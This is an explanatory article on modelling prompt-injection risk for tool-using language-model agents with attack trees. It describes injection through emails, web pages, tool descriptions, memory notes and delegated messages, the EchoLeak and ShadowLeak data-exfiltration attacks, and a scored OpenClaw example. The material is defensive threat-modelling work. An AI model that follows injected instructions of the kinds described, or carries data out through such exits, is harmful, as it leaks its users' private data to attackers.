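# Attack trees for tool-using language model agents, and how test results for single attack routes combine into the risk of the whole system

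## What are tool-using agents, prompt injection and attack trees?

An attack tree is a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into smaller goals and then into single steps. Security engineers have drawn attack trees since the 1990s, both for computer networks and for physical objects such as locks and safes. The method also suits language model agents, which are programs that let a language model read mail, browse the web, run code or move money on a user's behalf. An agent can encounter hostile text in many places. Security testers usually measure how often attacks succeed in each place separately, but these rates do not directly give the risk for the whole agent.

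### The agent loop

An agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", as Willison (2025) writes in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*. A tool is any function that the model can call through the surrounding program, such as a web search, a shell command or a function that sends email.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program first assembles a prompt from the developer's instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If the model requests a call, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

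The growth of the prompt matters for security because each new prompt contains the whole of the previous one, so a web page that the agent fetched at the third step is still in the prompt at the thirtieth. When a conversation becomes too long, however, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version. It also matters that nobody fixes the sequence of tool calls in advance. Muruaga (2026) points out in *Bounded Agents* that the sequence emerges as the model processes a context that includes retrieved documents, tool outputs and messages from other agents. Agents often exchange such messages when they delegate work: an orchestrator agent splits up a task and assigns the parts to sub-agents, which may delegate further. Long-term memory is another source of text. Willison advises building it as an extra set of tools, through which a note the agent saved last week can re-enter the prompt today.

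### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that an agent reads as data but follows as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. One candidate hides an instruction in their CV to approve it for interview. The model may follow this instruction instead of treating it as part of the CV to be scored.

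The candidate in this example has no access to the recruiter's system, so the injection is indirect, meaning that it arrives through content the user did not write. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into the application. According to Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, direct attacks came first, in September 2022, when Willison coined the term "prompt injection", and indirect ones followed in 2023. This change made the user the victim instead of the attacker. It also made attacks easier to scale, because one poisoned web page can reach every user whose agent retrieves it. Injection is more serious still when the target is an agent because, as *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) notes, an agent's actions change the underlying system, and the changes can outlast the session.

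Willison took the name from SQL injection, an older attack in which someone enters database commands into a field meant for data, such as a name. David C, a technical director at the Centre, thinks the comparison is dangerous because SQL injection has a proper fix. A developer can pass the command and the data to the database separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens so far. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) describes the same limitation in the architecture: the user's request, a stranger's email and a tool's output have different levels of trust, but the program joins them into a single sequence and the same layers of the model process all of it.

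Developers wrap each part of the sequence in tags that give it a role, such as system, user or tool, and train models to give some roles more authority than others. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models identify who is speaking largely by how a text sounds, so a command on a web page can pass for the user's words despite its tool tag. They made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to leak data, and measured how strongly the model's internal state represented the injected text as coming from the user. The success rate was 2% where that measure was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

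The tags may still have some effect. Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, attacked OpenClaw, an agent with access to a user's mail, chats and files, and found that instructions posted in a group chat succeeded every time with all five models they tried. They inspected the software and found that it passed messages from any group member to the model under the user role, while tool outputs had a separate role. But a group message that addresses the agent also sounds like a user's request, so this test cannot separate the effect of the tag from that of the wording.

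David C concludes that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that can be tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. On this view, developers can make prompt injection rarer and limit the damage, but cannot rule it out. The argument is based on how current models work and doesn't show how often injection will succeed against a particular model. Measuring that requires attacking the model and counting how many attempts succeed.

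### Attack success rate and pass rate

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal:

attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

The pass rate is one minus the attack success rate. Zhao and colleagues sent 50 malicious emails to OpenClaw running on the model GPT-5.3-Codex, and 10 of them worked, so the attack success rate was 10 ÷ 50 = 20% and the pass rate was 80%.

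Both numbers depend on what the tester counts as a success. Zhao and colleagues required that the injected text affected what the agent did and that the attacker's goal was achieved. The first condition excludes the agent's ordinary mistakes. For the second, they checked sent mail, transaction records and changed settings wherever the goal would leave such traces. Gupta and Tembey used a looser test because their experiment involved no tools. They counted an attack as successful when the model's reply materially followed the injected instruction, and as a failure when the model only quoted it, warned about it or refused it. They also distinguish the presence of an injection from its success, and cite earlier work on a small model, Qwen3-8B, showing that a model can notice an attack without resisting it. A probe of that model's internal state flagged an injection in 634 turns, and in 47% of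 them the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action.

A 20% success rate is an average across emails, and the chance for any given email may be much higher or lower. Zhao and colleagues recorded one run for each of their 50 emails, which combined ten ways of presenting an attack with five malicious goals. They would have found the same rate if ten of the emails worked every time and the other forty never did. In that case, an attacker who found one of those ten would succeed every time.

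### Schneier's attack trees

The security writer Bruce Schneier brought attack trees to a wide audience with his magazine article *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999). He begins by complaining that calling a system "secure" means little until we know from whom and for how long. His first example is a safe.

The root of the tree is the attacker's goal, opening the safe. Below it are four ways to do that: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange for it to be installed badly. Some of these break down further. To learn the combination, an attacker can find it written down or get it from the owner through bribery, threats or eavesdropping. The leaves are the steps that the analyst does not break down further.

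A node's gate determines how its children combine. An OR gate requires at least one child to succeed, as with the four ways of opening the safe, while an AND gate requires all of them to succeed. Eavesdropping has an AND gate because the attacker has to listen to a conversation and get the owner to say the combination during it.

Once the tree is built, the analyst gives each leaf a value and works upwards. The simplest values are "possible" and "impossible". In Schneier's sample tree, only two attacks are possible, cutting the safe open and bribing the owner, so those are the two to defend against. Costs are more informative than these labels. An OR gate takes the cost of its cheapest child, because an attacker with a choice will take the cheapest option. An AND gate takes the sum of its children's costs, because the attacker has to pay for every step. If listening in cost $25,000 and coaxing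 the owner into speaking cost $50,000 (invented figures), eavesdropping, which requires both, would cost $75,000. The value at the root is the cost of the cheapest attack on the safe. The analyst can identify that attack by tracing the value back down to the leaves it came from.

Schneier then uses the tree to test a defence. Among attacks that need no special equipment, bribery is the cheapest, at $20,000. If the owner pays the person who knows the combination a better salary, and this raises the price of a bribe to $80,000, the cost at the root rises only to $60,000, because hiring thugs is now cheaper. The defence adds $60,000 to the cost of one leaf but only $40,000 to the cost of opening the safe.

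Which leaves matter depends on the attacker. Schneier remarks that bored graduate students will probably not resort to bribery or blackmail, whereas organised criminals can afford expensive attacks and will risk prison. People also often worry about the wrong leaves. Users of the email encryption program PGP, for example, argued about the length of the encryption key, although it would be far easier for an attacker to record the victim's keystrokes. The method's main weakness is that a tree contains only the attacks somebody has thought of. Schneier suggests passing the tree to other people, over months if necessary, but admits that an attack may still be missing.

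Later writers made the definition formal. *A Survey of Automatic Generation of Attack Trees and Attack Graphs* (Konsta, Spiga and colleagues, 2023) gives a version in which an attack tree is a finite set of nodes with a relation that links each goal to its sub-goals. The relation contains no loops and leads from the root to every node. Some variants add a sequential AND gate, whose children must succeed in a set order.

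Three other kinds of model resemble attack trees.

- **Fault tree:** Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*, describe a diagram with the same gates for accidental failures, in which an OR gate takes the probability that at least one child fails, whereas in an attack tree it takes the highest value among its children.
- **Attack graph:** This is a map of the states a system can be in and the moves between them, and unlike a tree it may contain loops and more than one final goal, as Konsta and colleagues explain.
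- **Kill chain:** This is a list of the stages of an attack, such as the seven steps in Lockheed Martin's *Enhancing Cybersecurity with Cyber Kill Chain®* or the seven that Brodt and colleagues propose for attacks through prompts, which begin with the injection and end with the attacker's objective.

### A four-leaf tree for an email assistant

Consider an assistant that reads a user's inbox, opens links and documents, and sends replies. The attacker wants to obtain private mail. Getting the agent to follow an instruction is not enough for that, because the mail also has to leave the account. A small tree for this goal looks as follows:

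- **Root (AND gate):** private mail reaches the attacker
  - **Steering (OR gate):** the agent follows the attacker's instructions
    - Leaf 1: the instructions are in an incoming email
    - Leaf 2: the instructions are in a web page or document that the agent opens
  - **Exit (OR gate):** the agent passes the data out
    - Leaf 3: the agent sends an email to an outside address
    - Leaf 4: the agent makes a web request that contains the data

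The attacker needs one leaf from each half, which gives four combinations: 1 and 3, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, 2 and 4. Each is a minimal attack, meaning a set of leaves that reaches the root but would not if any leaf were removed. If the owner stops the assistant from emailing strangers, leaf 3 disappears and two minimal attacks remain. If the owner also removes leaf 4, none remains, however easily injected text can steer the model. Muruaga makes the same point more generally, that an agent with no means of external communication cannot leak documents, whatever an attacker injects. An agent permitted to read confidential documents and send external email can leak them without exceeding either permission.

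Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication the "lethal trifecta". The tree above has only two branches under its root because an email assistant has access to private data by design. If an agent had to obtain that access first, obtaining it would be a third branch under the same AND gate.

This tree covers only one goal. An attacker who wants the assistant to delete the user's mail doesn't need an exit, so the AND gate disappears and steering the assistant is enough. Under Schneier's rule, each goal gets its own tree, although trees may share parts.

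Schneier's main example uses cost, but he also lists probability of success among the values a node can carry. Probability is more useful here because the leaves differ much more in how often the attack works than in what it costs. Sending one more email costs an attacker almost nothing, whichever leaf it targets. Testers have begun to supply these probabilities for agents.

### One rate per leaf, one question about the root

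*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), a typical case, lists 14 attack vectors (concrete routes into a system) for a system of six cooperating agents and reports the success rate of each over 50 attempts with varied wording. For instance, malicious text in an outside service's response succeeded in 44% of attempts. When the vectors are grouped by type, the rates range from 19% for text that the attacker enters as a user to 43% for text that arrives through tool outputs.

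Before putting such a rate into a tree, the analyst must check which node it measures. Gupta and Tembey count an attack as successful once the model follows the instruction, which is the steering half of the email tree. Zhao and colleagues count it only when the attack achieves its goal, so if the goal is to forward private mail, their rate already covers both halves. Multiplying it by a separate rate for the exit would count the exit twice.

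Even with each route's success rate in its place on the tree, the owner of an agent still doesn't know how likely an attacker who can choose among the routes, and try again, is to reach the goal at the root. With the model Claude Opus 4.6, Zhao and colleagues recorded successes in 15 of 15 group-chat cases, 1 of 50 emails, none of 50 local documents, 2 of 4 code repositories and none of 50 posts on a public code-sharing page. The total is 18 successes in 169 cases, or 10.7%, the lowest of the five models. This total doesn't answer the owner's question either, because it depends on how many cases the testers wrote for each route. If they had written 50 group-chat cases instead of 15, and all had succeeded, the total would have been 26% for the same agent.

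## Where can an attacker get in, and how are the entry points found?

An analyst needs a list of the routes into a language model agent before drawing its attack tree. The routes fall into four groups: the content the agent reads, the tools it uses, the memory it keeps and the other agents it works with. Most routes end with the attacker's text in the model's prompt, but they differ in who can write that text and how long its effect lasts.

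### Injected content

The widest entry point is ordinary content: mail, web pages, documents and source code. An attacker needs only the user's address to reach an agent by mail, but must get the agent to open a web page. To use a shared document or code repository, the attacker needs permission to contribute or a user who trusts the attacker's files.

The injected text works as long as it stays in the prompt, usually until the session ends. Its source, such as a document planted in a company's searchable knowledge base, can last much longer. In the talk slides *Every Component Passed Review*, security architect Christian Schneider cites research in which attacks using five planted documents among millions succeeded more than 90% of the time against a simple search method. More elaborate search methods weaken the effect but don't remove it.

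The ShadowLeak attack targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that can connect to a Gmail account, through email. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), researchers sent an email containing instructions hidden from human readers. The agent collected sensitive data from the inbox and sent it out in a web request. The request came from the service rather than the user's computer, so a company monitoring its employees' machines might not have detected it. The researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in August. The attack was a demonstration and has no known victims.

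### Tools

Every tool comes with a written description, which the model reads when it decides what to call. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting an agent to servers that other people may run. Whoever writes such a server can therefore put text into the prompt before the agent has called anything. *Threat modeling agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026) gives the example of a developer who installs a tool for checking software packages. The tool's description also tells the agent to pass on the developer's credentials. The developer gets a correct answer about the packages and sees no sign of the theft.

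The tool's author, or someone who takes over the server, can change the description after the tool has been approved. The owner can record a fingerprint of the description at approval and compare it at every call. This catches a changed description but not a tool that keeps its description and behaves differently. An unnoticed change continues to have an effect for as long as the tool stays installed. Skills, which are packages of instructions that extend an agent, raise the same problem. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance, has started a separate top ten for them, which *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists as an incubator project.

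An attacker can also get in through a tool's output, because even a trustworthy tool can return text written by a stranger. The MCP specification requires servers to sanitise their outputs and advises the client, on the agent's side, to check them before the model reads them. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) compared the specification with the official software for building MCP connections and found that the software did neither. The paper documents a weakness, not an attack, but the software is downloaded more than 97 million times a month.

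An attacker may not need a hostile tool, because harmless tools can leak data when combined, such as one that reads documents and one that sends mail. Muruaga tested this by assuming that the attacker already controls the model and inserting the attacker's chosen tool call after the agent's first legitimate one. In the four simulated settings of AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents, between 75% and 100% of attempts to leak data succeeded. None succeeded once a checker outside the model enforced a set of rules, including a ban on certain combinations of actions.

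### Memory

An outsider normally cannot write to an agent's memory directly. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes how outside text gets there when the agent saves something from a web page, a tool's output or another agent's message. The paper sorts sources into three levels of trust. The user's own prompts are trusted, the output of audited tools is semi-trusted, and web pages, third-party documents and messages from outside agents are external.

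The agent can easily lose these labels when it summarises what it has read. It may summarise a stranger's page and save the summary under its own name. The entry then passes a check on who wrote it, because the agent is an authorised writer. An attacker can also spread the parts of an instruction over several sources and leave the agent to combine them.

In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how an instruction stored in an agent's memory affects its choice of tools. They took 36 tools from each of two common agent frameworks and gave each tool a safe and a risky version. They then stored an instruction favouring the risky version, cleared the conversation and set the agent a harmless task. With three models from 2025, the agent picked the risky version in more than 90% of tasks. It never did so when its memory was empty or held only harmless content. The effect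 persisted after more than 30 rounds.

The attacker in this laboratory test could talk to the agent, so the rates measure how strongly stored text steers an agent, but not how easily a stranger's email would end up in storage.

### Delegation

Agents that work together read each other's messages. Schneider describes a customer service system in which a triage agent reads customers' messages, a knowledge agent looks things up and a transaction agent changes accounts. Customers can write only to the triage agent, which has little power. But if that agent passes a customer's text along, the transaction agent receives it as a request from a fellow agent. Anyone who can write to the triage agent can then influence the transaction agent too.

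Authority also passes down the chain from user to orchestrator to sub-agent to tool, and it should shrink at each step. Muruaga notes that existing standards for delegated access can record who passed authority to whom, but do not compute a smaller permission at each step.

Zheng and Zhang show how this can go wrong with two protocols, MCP for tools and A2A (Agent-to-Agent) for handing tasks to other agents. They wrote formal models of the protocols and had a program search every state the models could reach for any that broke a security rule. When both protocols ran through a shared bridge, text injected through an MCP tool could widen an A2A delegation beyond what the user had granted. An analyst who examined either protocol alone would not find this flaw. Zheng and Zhang found 20 violations across five such combined models, but the study describes no real attack of this kind.

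The influence normally lasts for the task in hand. If a receiving agent saves the message, it lasts as long as the memory does.

### Drawing the system and listing its channels

To find these entry points in a particular system, analysts usually start with a data flow diagram. *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (2026) defines the diagram's four kinds of element. A process is any running code, a data store is a file or database, an external entity is a person or any code outside the owner's control, and a data flow connects the other three. Later versions of the diagram add trust boundaries, which are lines between areas with different levels of trust.

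Suppose the owner of the email assistant with the four-leaf tree has added a memory and another company's calendar tool. The external entities are the user, the people who send mail, the websites and the calendar company. The processes are the model, the tools and the program that runs the loop. The data stores are the mailbox and the memory.

Next the analyst marks the trust boundaries. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) divides a healthcare assistant system into eight areas, such as the user, the orchestrator and external resources. It treats every flow between areas as a possible attack path and assumes that flows inside an area are safe. That assumption is doubtful for an agent with a memory. If the program and its memory are in the same area, a summary containing a stranger's instruction can pass between them without crossing a boundary. Schneider avoids this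 by placing a boundary at every hand-off between inputs, planning, tools, memory and other agents.

The analyst then lists every channel that an outsider can write to, directly or not. For the email assistant, the list might be:

| Channel | Who can write to it | How long the text remains available |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming email | Anyone with the address | Until the user deletes the email |
| Web page | The site's owner, or anyone who can post there | Until someone edits the page |
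| Shared document | Anyone with editing rights | Until someone edits the document |
| Description of the calendar tool | The calendar company | While the tool is installed |
| Calendar invitation | Anyone who can send one | Until the user deletes the event |
| Note in memory | Outsiders only through the agent, by any channel above | Until someone deletes the note |

Finally, the analyst traces each channel through the system and asks at every step what the text could affect next. For instance, an invitation reaches the prompt as the calendar tool's output, and the agent may save a note about it. A week later, the note enters a new session, in which the agent can send mail. The six channels and two exits (outgoing mail and web requests) give 12 paths by which private mail could leave. An analyst who stopped at the first component the text reaches would miss some of them.

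### STRIDE and the EchoLeak attack

The standard way to examine such a diagram is STRIDE, a method from Microsoft named after six kinds of threat:

- spoofing, or pretending to be someone else
- tampering with data
- repudiation, or denying an action that nobody can prove
- information disclosure
- denial of service
- elevation of privilege, or gaining permissions one should not have

The analyst goes through the elements and asks which of the six apply to each.

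*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares three threat-modeling methods on one company's system, which reads customers' emails and writes market reports. Two methods that start from lists of attacks on AI flagged prompt injection at all four of the model-assisted steps. The method based on STRIDE did not list it, although the system reads mail and attachments from outside. That method did list tampering, which an analyst could take to include prompt injection, so the result depends partly on how the researchers matched threats to categories. The comparison also covers only one case.

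A larger difficulty is that every component can pass its review while the whole system is open to attack. The usual example is EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using an employee's mail and files. In January 2025 the security firm Aim Labs found that a single email could make Copilot leak that data. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public accounts.

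The attacker had no account in the victim's organisation and could only send mail. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot retrieved the email together with internal material and followed the email's instructions. It put sensitive data in the address of an image in its answer. The employee's program fetched the image automatically, without a click, and this request carried the data to the attacker.

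This path had three defences. A classifier screened incoming text for injections but let the email through. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed the attacker's link. The program loaded images only from approved addresses, but one approved Microsoft service could fetch outside pages on request.

Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its servers in May 2025 and reported no known use against customers. It rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave 7.5, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), which catalogues 487 public records of failures and flaws in AI systems, classes EchoLeak as a demonstrated capability and not as realised harm. This is typical of flaws that researchers report: only 5 of the 285 records from responsible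 disclosures or research demonstrations involved real harm, compared with 92 of the 110 attacks and attempts observed in the wild. These shares differ because of how each kind of event comes to light, so neither measures how often agents in use fail.

Schneider shows how a component-by-component review could have approved such an assistant. The mail system authenticates access to the mailbox, the retrieval step filters what it fetches, access controls protect the model, and the tools come from an approved list. On this account, the attack moved through components that all worked as designed.

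That goes a little too far, because the three defences were components too, and each failed at its own job. Someone testing the link filter alone could have found the gap, but it would have been much harder to see how much it mattered. By itself, the gap gave the attacker a link that the employee would still have had to click. Automatic image loading removed the need for a click, but the list of approved addresses would have blocked the request if it had not gone through the Microsoft service. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw that also began with an email and ended with inbox data in a link, but the user had to click that link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, about six months before Aim Labs found EchoLeak.

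The EchoLeak case is evidence against reviewing components in isolation, but not against STRIDE itself, because an analyst can ask the same six questions about a path. For EchoLeak's path, the information disclosure question is whether text from an outside sender can cause internal data to reach an outside address, and it clearly can. Schneider accepts this and says that the attack looks compliant when the analyst applies STRIDE to each component, but not when the analyst applies it to the path.

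STRIDE-per-interaction, an established variant of STRIDE, examines flows between elements. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) applies STRIDE at the points where data passes between parts of an agent, and *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds threats specific to AI and uses models to read the diagrams. The analyst must still decide which of an agent's many paths to try, because STRIDE does not identify them.

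### What the threat catalogues contribute

Catalogues of known threats help with that choice. The main ones for agents sort their entries in different ways.

| Catalogue | What it sorts | Size |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP agentic lists | Things that can go wrong | 15 threats in the 2025 guide, 10 risks in the later top ten |
| MITRE ATLAS | An attacker's aims and methods | 16 tactics and 84 techniques in late 2025 |
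| MAESTRO | Parts of the technology | 7 layers |
| Layered Attack Surface Model | Parts of the agent, and how slowly an attack unfolds | 7 layers by 4 time classes |
| Schneider's five zones | Places an attack passes through | 5 zones |

The OWASP lists name each threat and suggest countermeasures, but they don't show an analyst where in a particular system to look. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) gives the numbering of the 2025 guide as T1 to T15. *MATRA* (2026), a study of the OpenClaw agent, summarises the guide's scope as agent design, memory, planning, tool use and operation. The later OWASP top ten runs from goal hijacking to rogue agents.

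ATLAS, from the American non-profit MITRE, describes attacks from the attacker's point of view. A tactic is what the attacker wants at some stage, and a technique is a way of getting it. This makes ATLAS well suited to naming the steps along a path. The totals in the table come from *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* and are for the November 2025 version.

MAESTRO, a seven-layer model from the Cloud Security Alliance, works best as a final check for parts of the system the analyst has overlooked, such as logging or infrastructure. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) proposes the Layered Attack Surface Model, which also has seven layers but divides the system differently. Unlike MAESTRO, it gives memory its own layer.

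Chu's main addition is to sort attacks by whether they take effect within one model call, within one session or across several sessions. A fourth class covers attacks that lie in the model's weights or have no distinct payload. Chu sorted 116 papers into a grid of time classes and layers, making 144 placements because some papers belong in more than one cell. Only 9 placements fell in the two slowest time classes and the layers for cooperating agents, the wider ecosystem and governance. Chu did the sorting alone, so the exact counts are uncertain, but the shortage of work on slow attacks against groups of agents is clear.

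Schneider proposes using the five zones (inputs, planning, tools, memory and communication between agents) to apply OWASP's lists to a real design. The analyst follows each input from zone to zone and then looks up the name of each threat found along the way.

No catalogue of threats is complete. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 security frameworks against a list of 193 threats, and OWASP's agentic work came first with 65.3%. That figure is probably the average score as a percentage of the maximum, which is three. It is not the share of threats covered, since the same study reports that no framework covers most of any one category. If the lowest score is one, a framework that covered nothing would still get 33%. The researchers also used generative AI to draft the list, with expert review, so it is not an independent measure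 of the threats to agents.

### From a threat to an audit requirement

Once analysts have found a threat, they may have to show an auditor that a control addresses it. In May 2026 OWASP published a crosswalk, a table that matches its ten agentic risks with the requirements of AIUC-1. AIUC-1 is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's standard for AI agents and has about fifty requirements. An outside auditor certifies an agent for a year and retests it every quarter. Schneider tags each node of an attack tree with an OWASP risk and uses the crosswalk to find candidate requirements.

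They are only candidates, because the crosswalk shows which requirements are relevant to a risk, not whether they are enough. For a malicious tool server, it leads to a requirement to check model suppliers, which an agent could meet even if nobody had checked the tool's author.

The crosswalk also lists eight gaps, where OWASP recommends a control that AIUC-1 lacked or only partly included. The standard's July 2026 version narrowed several of them. For example, it requires agents to authenticate each other and lists signed messages between them as optional. It still doesn't require a kill switch to stop a compromised agent, or protection against someone resending an old but valid message. Schneider, who drew the zones and sells assessments based on them, observes that the gaps tend to lie at the hand-offs between zones. EchoLeak also crossed such hand-offs.

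### What counts as one vector

The catalogues also differ in what they count as a single route. OWASP's top ten for language model applications has one entry for prompt injection, whereas *MCP-38* (2026), a list of 38 threats to MCP systems, divides it into five. *MCP-38* separates direct from indirect injection because they require different detection methods. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* instead divides routes by boundary, and splits tampering in two because hostile data can enter where the program builds the prompt or where it starts a tool, and different code handles each.

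Other schemes count whole attacks. Kumar and colleagues give a campaign one record, however many malicious files it used. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) labels each threat separately by the components it affects, the boundaries it crosses and the security properties it violates. A web page that misleads the agent, leaves a note in memory and later triggers a payment is one attack in this scheme, but a count by component would include it at least twice.

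Claims of coverage depend on the same choice. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* reports that its tests represent 11 of 25 OWASP categories, counting a category as represented if the tests include at least one attack from it. The paper states that this does not mean the tests cover every variant.

In an attack tree, it makes sense to separate two routes when different people can write to them or different defences protect them, because their success rates can then differ. Splitting more finely can distort the totals. If a tester tries the email assistant's six channels, counting each as one vector, and only email works, the attacker succeeds on 1 of 6, or 17%. If the tester instead counts the subject line, body, attachment and sender's name as separate vectors, and all four work, the result is 4 of 9, or 44%, even though the assistant and the emails that can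 break it are the same.

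## What does an attack tree of a real agent look like?

MATRA, a threat-modelling method that Van hamme and colleagues published in May 2026, includes a full worked example on OpenClaw, the assistant that Zhao and colleagues attacked in their tests. Van hamme and colleagues described a plausible installation, drew attack trees for it and rated every route by judgement. They ran no attacks, so their ratings are not measured success rates.

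### The assistant and what its owner could lose

The imagined owner is a developer who runs a small online booking business alone and uses the agent OpenClaw on a personal computer. The developer gives the agent instructions through the chat service Telegram, for example to check new sign-ups or deploy a fix. An add-on lets the agent read and answer customers' support emails. The agent can also run shell commands, browse the web, edit files, send messages and search its long-term memory.

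The agent's working folder contains the platform's source code, the password for the live database and keys for outside services. The same database serves the website, the payment program and the reporting dashboard, so one bad query can affect paying customers immediately. OpenClaw can run commands inside a sandbox, a container closed off from the rest of the computer, but this is off by default and the developer hasn't turned it on.

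MATRA starts with the possible harm. Van hamme and colleagues list seven assets and ask what a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would mean for each. They arrive at nine impact scenarios.

| Asset | Impact scenario | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Keys for outside services leak | High |
| Messaging accounts | The agent sends unauthorised messages to customers or contacts | High |
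| Workspace files | Source code or secrets leak | High |
| Conversation history and memory | False or hostile notes enter long-term memory | Moderate |
| The agent application | A configuration change weakens the security controls | High |
| Production database | Heavy queries disrupt bookings and payments | High |
| Production database | Customers' personal data and booking records leak | High |
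| Production database | Booking or invoice records become corrupt | High |
| The platform's users | Messages from the agent trick customers into giving up their credentials | High |

The Moderate rating for memory covers damage to the memory itself. A hostile note could also later steer the agent towards any of the other eight scenarios.

Van hamme and colleagues next choose four possible sources of harm: a malicious customer with low capability, a competitor with moderate capability, an outsider who plants text on web pages, and accidents. They consider the customer the most realistic attacker, because customers already have a legitimate way to write to the agent. They leave out combinations in which the source has no motive or no route to the asset.

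### From impact to vector

Each tree has four levels. The impact is at the top, and below it are two objectives that must both succeed. Each objective divides into techniques, which are general methods, and each technique into the vectors that exist in this particular installation. A shortened tree for the malicious customer who wants other customers' data looks as follows:

- **Impact (AND gate):** other customers' records reach the malicious customer
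  - **Objective (OR gate):** the customer redirects the agent
    - Technique: prompt injection
      - Vector: instructions in an attachment to a support email
  - **Objective (OR gate):** the agent passes the records out
    - Technique: sending data with a tool
      - Vector: a shell command makes a web request
      - Vector: the message tool sends an email
    - Technique: putting data into a chat reply
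      - Vector: an image address contains the data, and Telegram loads the image automatically
      - Vector: a link contains the data, and the developer clicks it

Like the four-leaf tree for the email assistant, this one has only a steering half and an exit half, because the agent already has the database password. The whole attack can happen in a single agent turn, after the customer sends one email.

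The tree contains information that a list of threats lacks. The threat model in OpenClaw's documentation sorts threats by MITRE ATLAS tactic and labels each with its remaining risk, such as Medium for an attacker who scans the internet for exposed installations. The owner can't learn from that label what else the attacker would need to do, or which other threats would serve the same purpose.

### Scoring the customer-data tree

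Every vector starts with two ratings. The first, capability fit, compares the attacker's capability with the skill that the vector requires.

| Attacker's capability | Low skill required | Moderate skill required | High skill required |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | High |
| Moderate | High | High | Moderate |
| Low | High | Moderate | Low |

The second rating, residual likelihood, is how likely an attempt is to succeed against the controls already in place. A second table combines the two ratings into a likelihood for the vector.

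| Capability fit | Low residual likelihood | Moderate residual likelihood | High residual likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Moderate | High | High |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |

If emailing the records out requires moderate skill, a customer with low capability has a moderate fit. The default installation doesn't limit whom the agent can email, so the residual likelihood is high and the second table gives High. The link in a chat reply scores lower because the developer has to click it. Its residual likelihood is moderate, which combined with a moderate fit gives Moderate.

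Three steps lead from the vectors to the risk:

1. Each objective takes the highest value among its vectors, because the attacker can choose the easiest. Both objectives are High.
2. The impact takes the lowest value among its objectives, because the attacker needs both. The likelihood is therefore High.
3. The analyst multiplies likelihood by impact, counting Low as 1, Moderate as 2 and High as 3. The result is 3 × 3 = 9, which MATRA labels Very High.

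Van hamme and colleagues warn that taking the highest and then the lowest value may understate the risk when several moderate routes interact.

They then turn on the sandbox and cut off its network access, so shell commands can no longer make web requests and that vector's residual likelihood drops to Low. But only shell commands and file operations run inside the container. The message tool runs outside it and can still send email, and Telegram still loads images. The highest likelihood among the exits is still High, so the risk stays at 9.

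To reduce the risk, the owner has to close the exits that the sandbox leaves open. An allow-list restricts which addresses the agent can email, and output sanitisation removes or rewrites links that contain data before a reply reaches Telegram. With both in place, every exit is Low. Steering the agent is still High because the agent has to read support mail, but the likelihood is the lower of the two objectives' ratings, which is now Low. The risk is 1 × 3 = 3, or Moderate.

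Both controls are necessary under this rule. The allow-list alone would leave the exit at High because of the image vector, and sanitisation alone would leave it at High because of email. The sandbox also has to stay on, or the shell command would be open again. Reducing likelihood could not bring the score below 3, the lowest value the scale allows for a High impact.

The drop to 3 also depends on the skill rating. In the second table, a vector falls from High to Low only if its fit is moderate. If an analyst rated the skill required for the exits as low, the fit would be high, and the same controls would lower the exits only to Moderate. The risk would then be 2 × 3 = 6, or High. That rating would be easy to defend, since Van hamme and colleagues write that the attack requires no technical sophistication beyond writing a convincing message that contains instructions.

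Like the message tool, the browser runs outside the container. Neither an email allow-list nor sanitised replies would by themselves stop it from opening a web address that contains customer data, so an owner who adopts these controls should check that route separately.

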